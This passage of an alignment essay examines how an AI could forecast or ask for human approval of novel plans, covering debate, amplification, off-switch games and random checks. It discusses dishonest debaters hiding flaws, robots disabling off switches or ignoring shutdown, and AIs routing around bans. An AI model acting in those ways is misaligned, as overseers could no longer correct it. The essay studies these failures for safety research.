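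A size limit avoids this problem. A model of eight planets with seven numbers each, stored to sixteen digits, holds 896 digits at any moment, which is surely too little to be a person. A test can therefore pass small models of the solar system without examining each one. It could pass a regression on a hundred facts about the man at seventy in the same way, but a size limit can't clear a network of 70 billion parameters.

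A more awkward problem is that the AI may unintentionally search for whatever the test has missed. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI that wants to make people happy. When it plans to give them heroin, its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. When they ban a list of drugs, it starts to research a drug that isn't on the list. Each ban removes the AI's preferred option and leaves the most similar one that the ban doesn't cover.

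Suppose an AI has a million candidate models of Hugh, 1,000 of them are people, and its test catches 999 of those. If the models that are people predict Hugh best, the AI will pick the one the test missed and use it for every forecast, even though the test caught 99.9% of the people. If being a person gives a model no advantage, the chance of picking that one is about one in a million, although the AI might still run it briefly to compare it with the others. Someone who rejects step 4 can therefore make do with a much weaker test.

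Christiano replied to the heroin example that a system built to maximise something, with a list of exceptions, looks "totally doomed", and that sensible designers wouldn't build one. Yudkowsky thought their real disagreement was over whether advanced AIs will maximise anything over a rich set of options. He guessed that Christiano would say approval-directed agents won't, and he bet that they will. Yudkowsky seems to be right about the choice of predictor, since training a network is a search for the model that best fits the data.

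Running the test could also do the harm it is meant to prevent, as Bogdan Butnaru pointed out on Arbital. If the test starts a program and asks whether it feels conscious, any harm has begun before the test can answer "don't know". Even a test that only analyses the program might be complex enough to create a person in the process, including when the program itself would have been harmless to run. We therefore need to know that the test is safe before we run it, so we can't use the test to check itself.

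The regress stops if the test is simple enough for people to vouch for directly. Nobody would worry about a program that counts the operations another program will perform and approves it if the count is below some low limit. But a test that simple will probably return "don't know" for any good model of Hugh. Butnaru's point rules out the natural way to get a more discerning test, having a sophisticated AI study each model closely.

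If Seth's biological view is right, the test could be much simpler. It could ignore the program and pass anything that runs on ordinary chips, so disguised programs, Turing-completeness and Butnaru's regress wouldn't matter. But only someone with an extremely good argument for that view should rely on this test, because if the view is wrong, the test would also pass any conscious program running on those chips.

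### An AI that does not model minds

Another option is to build an AI that doesn't model people in detail at all. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a genie, Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, that may use only an approved class of models of minds. The hope is that such an AI could still be extremely good with materials and technology. It would also be worse at manipulating its programmers, since it couldn't test arguments on a detailed model of them.

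A behaviorist genie might well discover the memory treatment, because the chemistry doesn't involve anyone's opinions. But it might not notice that patients remember their weddings and no longer care about them. For that, it would need some idea of what caring is, or at least a questionnaire that somebody else designed. It would also struggle to forecast whether the man at seventy would refuse. If its approved models could use only facts such as age, race and politics, it would probably do little better than guessing the most common answer, like Park and colleagues' simplest simulations. Simulations based on interviews did better, but they needed a large language model to interpret the interviews, and nobody has certified that such a model is not a person.

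So a behaviorist genie avoids step 5 largely by not forecasting approval. People would have to judge its plans themselves, and it would also be worse at understanding their instructions. Yudkowsky notes on Arbital that even the directions on a toaster oven are easier to understand with a model of the person who wrote them.

The restriction is also hard to enforce. The AI, or whoever monitors it, has to notice every time it starts to model a human, even when it is predicting something that humans affect, such as the price of bread or whether patients will remember to take their tablets. In one version, people who understand the AI's whole algorithm approve each new subject before it can think about it. If it proposed one new human-related subject a second, they would have 86,400 to check each day. In the other version, the AI itself detects when a problem involves modelling humans and sends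 it to the approved models. This probably requires a nonperson predicate good enough to cover everything the AI might think.

Christiano makes two objections on the page. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thinks they would do so only if the world, or one group in charge of it, were very well coordinated and all the reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed. He also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier. If an AI is more or less under control but becomes dangerous when it thinks about people, he considers that a "super scary bug" that will probably cause trouble elsewhere.

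The first objection is hard to answer, especially now that the most capable AI systems are language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing. A developer who wanted a behaviorist genie would have to start from something very different. The second objection works well against the fear of manipulation, since an AI that would manipulate its programmers whenever it understood them has bad aims that a restriction only hides. It works less well against mind crime, because an AI with excellent aims that always obeyed its programmers could still wrong the people inside its predictions if neither it nor its programmers knew they were there.

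## Can an unfamiliar judgement be broken into familiar ones?

A less drastic option than a behaviorist genie is to forecast only the judgements that are easy to forecast. Step 2, that a superhuman AI's plans lie outside anything people have judged, is about whole plans. Nobody has judged the memory treatment, but people have judged many smaller matters that bear on it, such as whether a grandfather who no longer asks about his family has lost something, or whether a doctor who doesn't mention a side effect has behaved badly.

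Decomposition means splitting a hard judgement into small ones that people can make reliably. If it works for the memory treatment, an approval predictor only has to imitate a person thinking for a few minutes about each ordinary question, which learned predictors do fairly well, and then combine the answers. Step 2 could then be true without making the forecast any harder.

### A tree of Hughs

Christiano calls his version HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, Hugh has a question to answer and a machine that will answer other questions for him. The machine gives whatever answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. In effect he is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano wrote that he knew of no better way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought this one had plenty of problems.

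Let Hugh be the man at seventy, and give him and each copy ten minutes. The question at the top is whether he approves of taking the memory treatment. He might split it like this:

- How bad is my memory likely to get without it?
- Does it work as well as its makers claim?
- What would I lose if I cared less about my past?
  - Which of the things I do every year do I do because of the past?
  - Would my brother and I still have anything to talk about?
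  - Do I pity the people I know who never think about the past?
  - When has caring about the past made me unhappy?
  - Would I still keep promises I made long ago?
- How would my wife and children take it?
- Could I stop if I regretted it, and would I still want to?

A copy of Hugh can answer the question about his brother in ten minutes, and the question involves nothing new to him. Each copy sends his answer to whoever asked, and the Hugh at the top reads five short answers before giving his verdict.

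Splitting a judgement among many Hughs changes what is being predicted as well as the method. In the notation A(p, d, t, h), each Hugh has a small t, but h is now an enormous staff of Hughs. Their verdict may differ from what one Hugh would say after an afternoon on his own, and it might be better.

One reader of Christiano's essay objected that the definition may have many solutions, some of them weird. For instance, if Hugh always repeated whatever the machine told him, any answer would fit the definition. A tree with a fixed number of levels doesn't have this problem, because the Hughs at the bottom must answer without consulting anyone.

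However, such a tree with five sub-questions per question and six levels below the top contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 questions. Answering them at ten minutes each would take about 3,255 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Nobody could do that for every plan an AI considers, so Christiano and others looked for ways to get the tree's answer without answering every question in it.

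### Amplification and debate

Iterated amplification trains a model to answer as the tree would. It starts with a learned predictor that imitates Hugh on questions he can answer alone in ten minutes. Hugh then takes a harder question, splits it into five, reads the predictor's answers to those and writes his own. This step is called amplification because the predictor lets Hugh do more than he could alone. In the next step, distillation, the designers collect many such answers and train a new predictor to give them directly. Hugh then uses the new predictor to help with even harder questions. After six rounds, the latest predictor directly approximates the six-level tree's answer, and Hugh has never spent more than ten minutes on a question. However, each predictor can repeat the previous one's mistakes and add its own.

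Debate uses competition to pick out the part of the tree that matters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, which both sides chose because they thought it decisive, rather than a full comparison of Alaska and Bali.

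If the debaters are good enough, that single line is evidence about the whole tree. In the memory example, the judge would look at one question on each of seven levels, which would take seventy minutes instead of 3,255 hours. Designers can reduce the judge's time further by training a model to predict the judge's decisions.

Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to show that a judge who can only do quick calculations can referee any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. This assumes that both debaters play perfectly. For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but he can ask her for the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points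 out a wrong one. After about thirty halvings they are arguing over a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

The proposal in "AI Safety via Debate" depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper describes this as an empirical matter, and later work has tested it.

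### When one answer in a hundred is wrong

Suppose each copy of Hugh answers wrongly 1% of the time, and one wrong answer anywhere makes the verdict wrong. The chance that all 19,531 answers are right is 0.99^19,531, or about 6 in 10⁸⁶. A tree with only three levels below the top has 156 questions and would be right only 21% of the time. For the big tree to be right 90% of the time, the copies could make only about one mistake per 185,000 questions.

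But one wrong answer doesn't always spoil the verdict. Suppose instead that each Hugh goes with the majority of his five answers, that the five always agree when nobody makes a mistake, and that mistakes are independent. Three of the five would have to be wrong to mislead him, which hardly ever happens, so the error rate stays at about 1% at every level. The same tree with the same people is therefore either useless or 99% reliable, depending on whether its questions can each decide the verdict alone or serve as checks on one another. Most real judgements involve both kinds of question. The memory treatment raises a few that could decide the matter alone, such as whether the drug works.

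Designers could make each answer more reliable by asking every question seven times and taking the majority answer. The total time would rise to about 22,800 hours. If mistakes were independent, the chance that every majority was right would rise to 99.3%. But seven copies of Hugh are likely to misunderstand the same question in the same way. Repetition helps correct slips of attention, but not mistakes that come from how Hugh thinks.

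*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Panels of seven language models judged a debate and then discussed it, after the researchers had deliberately given some members a false belief about the topic and others a true one. When all seven were copies of the same model, discussion didn't help, and accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%. When the panel mixed different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, minority members who were right gave way 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those who were wrong. In the mixed panels, minority members who were wrong gave way more often than those who were right. The panel members were language models, not people, but HCH is also a panel of copies, on a huge scale.

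Consulting a mixture of people would help with factual questions, since it doesn't matter who checks whether the drug works. It would help less with questions about what the man cares about, because if his neighbours answer those, the tree no longer predicts his approval.

The 1% figure is also too low for questions about values, because people reverse their verdicts on moral dilemmas far more often than that within a week. A search for plans that the tree will approve would also favour plans on which the Hughs make mistakes.

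### Arguments that hide their mistakes

Researchers tested decomposition on people before language models were good enough to take part. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, gave each participant a few minutes with one fragment of a larger task. This work was based on the factored cognition hypothesis, roughly that a big enough HCH tree could answer the questions we care about.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems between people, with other people as judges. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges couldn't simply solve the problems. Dishonest debaters soon found ways to cheat, such as dodging questions or using an ambiguous word and deciding later what it had meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them.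 One change let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had read the debate only up to the ambiguous statement, so debaters had to settle their meaning in advance.

They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Quick tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But working out which one would take him much of the way to finding the factors, and that may be more than any computer can do. The dishonest debater can keep splitting these claims into claims about smaller ranges, and a judge who checks one small range will almost always find that the claim about it is correct.

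A dishonest debater could argue in the same way that the man would approve of the memory treatment, because he would be content at eighty and thinks that this contentment should settle the matter. The opponent may have excellent evidence that the man would refuse, perhaps from the way he talks about his wedding, and still not know which of the two claims is false.

A judge can find it hard to tell an honest argument from a flawed one. In the physics debates, an honest argument could run to about thirty steps, with less than half of it written out, and a mistake in any of many steps could invalidate it. At the end of one such argument, the two sides might disagree over whether a statement was certain or 96% likely. Barnes and Christiano thought that judges would often need to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask. They concluded that debate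 can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to check for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. The comments describe the same problem for amplification. Hugh may split a question into parts that the predictor can't answer, and nobody can tell a bad split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed new rules to deal with this. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until a human judgement settles the last one. Alice earns points only when she gets the direction right,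 in proportion to the size of Bob's errors.

Suppose Alice makes five claims, and both she and Bob know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, while insisting that they are not all true. If Alice picks a claim at random, it will probably be true, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 1/5. If she tries the same trick one level down, he will be off by about 1/25. She can't gain much this way, so hiding the mistake no longer benefits her.

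Bob can use the same answer against an honest Alice, which limits the method. If her argument needs all five claims to be true, he can say that one of them is probably false and that he doesn't know which. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. In their example, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. By the same definition, a claim that needs all five of its supporting statements to be true has a ρ of 5, and one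 that needs only a majority of the five has a ρ of 5/3.

The difference grows with depth, because the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) for a tree with d levels below the top. With six such levels, that is about 1/36 for the majority and 1/78,125 for the chain. Splitting each claim into more parts also increases the computation Bob may need, which is proportional to q × 2^(3q) for q parts. Going from five parts to ten multiplies it by 65,536. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version of the main theorem by redefining stability.

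If no stable argument exists, the rules favour Bob, and the claim loses even if it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it means an approval predictor would turn down some plans that people would approve. The man's verdict on the memory treatment might well be unstable in this sense, because a single consideration, such as what would become of his feelings for his wife, could outweigh all the others.

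### How good are the judges?

The theorem assumes that the human's final judgements are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption in a related case, where a person questions one AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Trials of debate give some idea of how high these error rates can be.

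In Carro and colleagues' trial with people, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Judges who questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy rose most, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when small groups voted and gave more weight to confident members. Letting the groups talk before deciding didn't improve accuracy further.

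Debate therefore helped people, who would have got 50% by guessing between two answers. But 65% is far below the 99% that Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might need. Even when people were at least 85% confident, they were right only three quarters of the time.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can lead judges away from the truth. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, and rewrote one side's speeches to use a trick such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only tricks that worked on at least one of six language models, so a typical trick may have less effect. Speaking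 order mattered more than the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Judges who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may not carry over to approval, since there is no physical evidence about whether a man ought to care about his wedding. All of these trials also used questions with known answers, so nobody had to predict what someone would think of an unprecedented outcome.

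Larger trees also need the weaker system to keep up with the stronger one at every level. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, with language models in both roles. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games in eleven. They considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step, much as each predictor helps to train the next in amplification. They estimated that the best such chain across a gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate, and between 9% and 14% of the time in the three other games they tried, such as spotting a hidden flaw in a program. All the figures fell further for stronger systems. Even debate's success rate is too low to rely on for an irreversible decision.

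### Judgements that may not split

Experts often know things they can't justify step by step. Barnes and Christiano thought an expert could reasonably be 90% confident about far more questions than the expert could answer with a written argument that a layperson could check. A doctor who has seen a thousand patients may be right that this one will regret the treatment but be unable to say why. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, since a computation that is short for the AI may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge.

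In 2018 Yudkowsky criticised amplification more broadly. He argued that a Hugh who works for ten minutes and then forgets everything can't learn a difficult subject, and he doubted that thousands of such people could understand it together by passing notes. They could follow simple rules, as the parts of a computer do, but then the intelligence would come from the rules, and Hugh's good intentions would no longer guarantee a good result. This criticism matters more for exotic nanotechnology than for the memory treatment, which the man can understand in an afternoon. Byrnes is also sceptical, and expects amplified systems to matter about as much to the arrival of superintelligence as search engines do.

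Yudkowsky also worried that a learned imitation of Hugh would differ from Hugh in ways nobody intended, and a tree would combine thousands of these imitations. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute an alarming version of this worry, in which the part of an imitator that decides what to think about next starts to pursue its own goals in the outside world. They argue that this part would have learned a simpler picture, in which its choices affect only the computation it belongs to, so it would have no reason to pursue outside goals. Their argument is about catastrophe, so the imitations could still be harmless but wrong.

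The memory treatment raises a more basic problem. The questions in the list, including the one about the man's brother, are all familiar. But the Hugh at the top still has to weigh the memory against the caring, and splitting up the rest of the question doesn't make that any more familiar. He could ask his copies about similar trade-offs, such as whether he would accept a painkiller that made music dull. But he would then have to judge how similar those cases are to this one, and that new judgement may be just as hard to forecast.

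Judging a life may also require seeing all of it. Two lives could contain the same good and bad years in opposite orders, and many people would prefer the one that improves. A copy of Hugh who examines one year can't tell which life that year belongs to. Copies can pass summaries up the tree, but a person reads perhaps 2,400 words in ten minutes, while a two-hour interview about someone's life comes to about 18,000, so whoever writes the summary has to choose which events to include and might leave out a wedding.

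These objections don't apply to every plan. Whether to build a new kind of bridge probably comes down to cost, safety and who has to move house, and people have weighed those against each other many times. Decomposition seems most promising for plans that combine familiar things in new ways, and least promising for plans that would change what people value.

### Many short imitations or one long one

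If the AI had to emulate Hugh for a three-hour afternoon, it would create one simulated person and then switch him off. If it had to emulate every Hugh in the tree, it would create 19,531 of them, switch each off after ten minutes, and run about 1,100 times as many hours of simulated life. Someone who objects to mind crime mainly because it deletes people should find the tree far worse, but someone who objects mainly to the suffering might find it only somewhat worse, since ten minutes spent remembering a brother is probably less distressing than an afternoon spent deciding whether to stop caring about one's past.

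The tree's questions may not need emulations at all, because a ten-minute answer is easier to imitate than an afternoon's thought. Predicting Hugh's answer to the question about the brother takes some information about the two men and very little about the rest of Hugh's mind. If a language model of 70 billion parameters wrote out the thoughts of every Hugh in the tree, it would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take one H100 chip roughly two hours. The least demanding brain emulation would need about 600 times as many operations for a single hour.

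This helps with step 5 only if the short imitations are not people. Their simplicity is a reason to think they aren't, though not a conclusive one. Their shortness is a weaker reason, because a person who exists for ten minutes is still a person. Even if none of the 19,531 pieces is a person, together they might be one if functionalism is true. That seems unlikely for a tree that mostly passes short notes upwards, but functionalism, which is also why people worry about emulations, gives no general reason to rule it out.

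Christiano's plan for having an AI recognise mind crime needs a description of each computation in ordinary language. The notes in a tree supply part of that description, because people can read every question and answer. Someone checking the tree could see that one of the Hughs had written that he was frightened, but not what happened inside the predictor while it wrote the notes. Amplification removes even the notes, because its purpose is to replace the tree with a single network that gives the answer at once. Designers can therefore keep a tree that they can partly read and generate 19,531 answers every time they use it, or distil it into a predictor that takes little compute to run but is as hard to inspect as any other.

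## Can a system ask people instead of predicting them?

An AI that has found the memory treatment can describe it to the man at seventy and ask whether he wants it. His answer replaces the forecast, so nobody has to simulate him, and step 1, which says that a safe AI must predict approval, is false for that decision. But people can't answer every question an AI might ask, so it still has to predict which questions are worth their time, which is much easier than predicting the verdict.

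### When a question is worth asking

Suppose carrying out a plan is worth 10 if the man approves of it and −100 if he disapproves, and dropping a plan is worth 0. Asking him a question subtracts 1, because it takes up his time, and his answers are always right. Let p be the AI's estimate of the probability that he approves.

- If the AI goes ahead without asking, it can expect 10p − 100(1 − p), which is 110p − 100.
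- If it asks and follows his answer, it can expect 10p − 1.
- If it drops the plan, it gets 0.

The AI does best to go ahead when p is above 99%, ask when p is between 10% and 99%, and drop the plan when p is below 10%. The predictor therefore only has to sort plans into these three bands. Forecasts of 40% and 80% both lead the AI to ask, so it doesn't matter which is closer to the truth. If the AI couldn't ask, it would drop every plan below about 91% and go ahead with the rest, including some that the man had about a 9% chance of rejecting.

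More generally, if a good plan gains G, a bad one loses L and asking reduces the payoff by c, the AI should ask when the probability p that the plan is good lies between c/G and 1 − c/L. With c = 1, raising L from 100 to 10,000 moves the upper limit from 99% to 99.99%, so the AI asks in more cases as mistakes become more serious.

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano mentions a function he had written to choose between two methods for one step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples and trained a model to decide when to use each method and when to ask him for more examples.

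This greatly weakens step 3. Two learned predictors might both match every recorded verdict, yet one might give the memory treatment a 95% chance of approval and the other 20%. The AI would ask in either case. The rule fails only if the predictor is confident and wrong, and an AI that searches through a million plans tends to find the ones its predictor overrates. Its designers could therefore have it ask about the plan it selects in each search, whatever the predicted approval, which takes one question per search instead of a million.

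### When the answer may be wrong

If the man's answer differs from his considered verdict 10% of the time, whichever way that verdict goes, asking is worth 10 × 0.9p − 100 × 0.1(1 − p) − 1, or 19p − 11. It is the best choice only when p is between about 58% and 98%. The lower limit changes most because, among plans he probably dislikes, a mistaken yes is likely and causes a large loss.

Asking again helps. If the AI repeats the question a week after a first yes, and goes ahead only after a second yes, asking is worthwhile from about 25%. That figure assumes that his mistakes on the two days are independent, but a description that misled him the first time will probably mislead him again.

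Asking the man about one plan after another makes a mistaken approval more likely. If he rejects the search's top plan, the AI may offer him the second, then the third, and so on. Even if he would dislike all of the first ten on reflection, there is a 65% chance that he mistakenly says yes to at least one. Repeated asking then selects for his mistakes, just as a search might select for a predictor's.

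People who answer many questions can be wrong far more than 10% of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example. Claude Code is a program that writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve individual commands. Users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use the program in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

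If the man caught 13.6% of bad plans and approved every good one, asking him would be worthwhile only when p was between about 91% and 93%. If he caught 5%, asking would never be worthwhile. The testers may have been careless because they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making a case for its own product. Even so, asking is clearly worthwhile across a wide middle range of p only if people read the questions.

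An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It assessed whether each command was harmful, not whether the testers would click yes, which they nearly always did. Its assessments were probably closer to what the testers would have said after thinking about the commands. So a person's actual answer is not always better evidence of their considered verdict than a good learned predictor.

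Users were much more careful when Claude presented a whole plan, and rejected 39% of those plans. This is a reason to ask about a few complete plans rather than every step. Experienced users already seem to work somewhat like this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic analysis which found that they let Claude Code approve more of its own actions but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. Claude Code also paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

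### Will the AI want to ask?

The decision rule assumes an AI that follows it. Assistance games are a way to study whether an AI would have its own reasons to ask. In these games, a human and an AI work towards the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed this kind of game in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The AI has to work out the reward from what the human does, so the human may act partly to teach it.

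*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for a class of these games in which one step can settle the AI's uncertainty, as one question might settle whether the man wants the treatment. Most experiments before *AssistanceZero* (2025) involved about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* involved about 10⁴⁰⁰, which is closer to the variety of things people want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off. Acting brings her some value U, which she knows and the robot doesn't, and switching off brings her 0. If she always picks the option with the higher value, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

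With the numbers used above, waiting is worth 10p, and its advantage over the robot's next best option is the smaller of 10p and 100(1 − p). That advantage is 5 when p is 50%, about 9 when p is 91%, 1 when p is 99%, and 0 when the robot is certain. The rule for asking is therefore the same as in the off-switch game with 1 subtracted from the value of waiting.

The robot has this incentive only if the human's choice gives it information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the robot's other options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To model a fallible adult, they assume that she lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, she would approve 73% of plans worth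 10 and only about one in 22,000 of those worth −100. Under this model, people make few mistakes when a lot is at stake, which is hard to reconcile with testers approving 86% of dangerous commands.

A robot that is sure of the answer has no reason to wait for a human who might be wrong. That is harmless if the robot is right, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible goals removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The robot becomes certain of something false and no longer treats the human's objection as evidence that it is wrong.

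An AI may also stop deferring before it is certain what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their result depends on the robot having no source of information except the human's choice. If the robot could learn about her goals in another way, it might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide. An AI that expected to learn what people want by watching them could have this incentive from the start.

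A defender can answer that an AI that considered every possible goal and learned properly from what it saw would find the right one, so it would not need to ask. But this works only if the designers included the right goal among the possibilities. For a novel plan, they may not know what to include, because the man has never had to compare a perfect memory with caring about what is in it.

Designers can't solve this by making the AI doubt everything, either. In the off-switch game, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and exaggerating its doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

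Later models give the human more to decide. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can't override the AI if it chooses to act, so safety depends on the AI choosing to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for each question and each act of oversight, and lets the human learn from the fact that the AI asked. A question works as a warning if the AI asks only when it has doubts. When a program asks about every command, its requests don't serve as warnings, which may be part of why people stop reading them.

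### Asking when the models of Hugh disagree

Another approach is to have the AI copy Hugh and ask him when it isn't sure what he would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps many models of the person it is copying and weights each by how well it predicts the person's past choices. The imitator gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person with the remaining probability.

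Suppose three models of Hugh give a 90%, a 60% and a 20% chance that he would accept the memory treatment. The imitator would accept on his behalf with probability 20%, the lowest chance of accepting that any model gives, and refuse with probability 10%, the lowest chance of refusing. It would ask him with the remaining 70%. If all three models gave 60%, it would never ask, because their predictions would not differ. The imitator asks when it has too little information about Hugh, whereas the three-band rule also asks when Hugh himself is undecided. For an irreversible treatment, the three-band rule is clearly better.

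Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million models of her and asked her for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. No client ever left. Clients wanted nothing on most steps, so it is fairer to compare the number of times she was asked with the roughly 12,300 requests, of which she had to handle about 4%.

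They also proved a limit on how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability that it asks at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12). |A| is the number of possible actions, w is the initial weight of the true model of the person, and α sets how poorly supported a model can be before the imitator ignores it.

The limit means that questions become rarer, but they need not stop. If θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum of its cubes would stay finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keep asking indefinitely. The limit is also far too loose for a designer to estimate how many questions to expect. For the travel agent, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

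Two features make the result useful for novel plans. The proof doesn't assume that the world can restart after a mistake, so it applies to irreversible decisions. And models that agree on every past case can still disagree on a new one, and that disagreement makes the imitator ask the person in the situation that step 3 describes. Cohen and colleagues also show that an event that would be very unlikely if the person made all the decisions remains unlikely when the imitator makes most of them.

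These guarantees require the true model of the person to be among the imitator's models from the start. Cohen and colleagues say this is often unrealistic because any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. If every model of Hugh has learned that people want cures for dementia, and none can represent how he feels about his past, they may all confidently predict that he would take the drug. A system can't ask about a possibility it can't represent, a weakness Carey also found in assistance games.

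### Random checks

Christiano proposes guarding against false confidence by checking some forecasts at random. In the scheme he describes in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system that needs feedback first flips a coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. If it lands heads, the system consults a human. Either way, the system acts on its forecast of what the human would say if the coin came up heads. The real answer can arrive long after the action, so the human can take days to give it. Christiano also imagines a "democracy-in-the-loop", in which a whole public occasionally gives the verdict.

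At that rate, a system making a billion decisions a year would consult people 10,000 times a year, or about 27 times a day. Christiano argues against reducing the rate to zero, because people who are never consulted forget how to judge and a weak predictor needs fresh answers to learn from. A strong predictor needs fewer, because it can learn from everything else people say. For example, if someone asks movers to be careful with the boxes, it can predict that the person would object to the boxes being dropped.

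The randomness matters because the system can't know beforehand which forecasts someone will check. Christiano explains in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the checked decisions are therefore a fair sample of all decisions, so a predictor that does well on them must do well in general. This removes the problem of distribution shift.

But a system can do well in general and still cause rare disasters. If its predictor is wrong about one unusual kind of plan, and it consults people about one plan in 100,000, chosen at random, it will on average carry out about 100,000 plans of that kind before it asks anyone about one. Random checks suit frequent, minor mistakes, such as badly worded emails, but a single unchecked mistake with the memory treatment could be disastrous.

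That is a reason to follow Christiano's advice that Arthur should sometimes consult Hugh even when Arthur knows the answer. Suppose Arthur forecasts a 99.9% chance of approval. If he is right, asking gains 0.1 by catching a rare mistake and loses 1 for the consultation, a net loss of 0.9. If the true chance is 95%, asking has a net gain of 4. Arthur should therefore ask if there is more than about an 18% chance that the true figure is 95%. That threshold seems low for a plan unlike anything in his training data.

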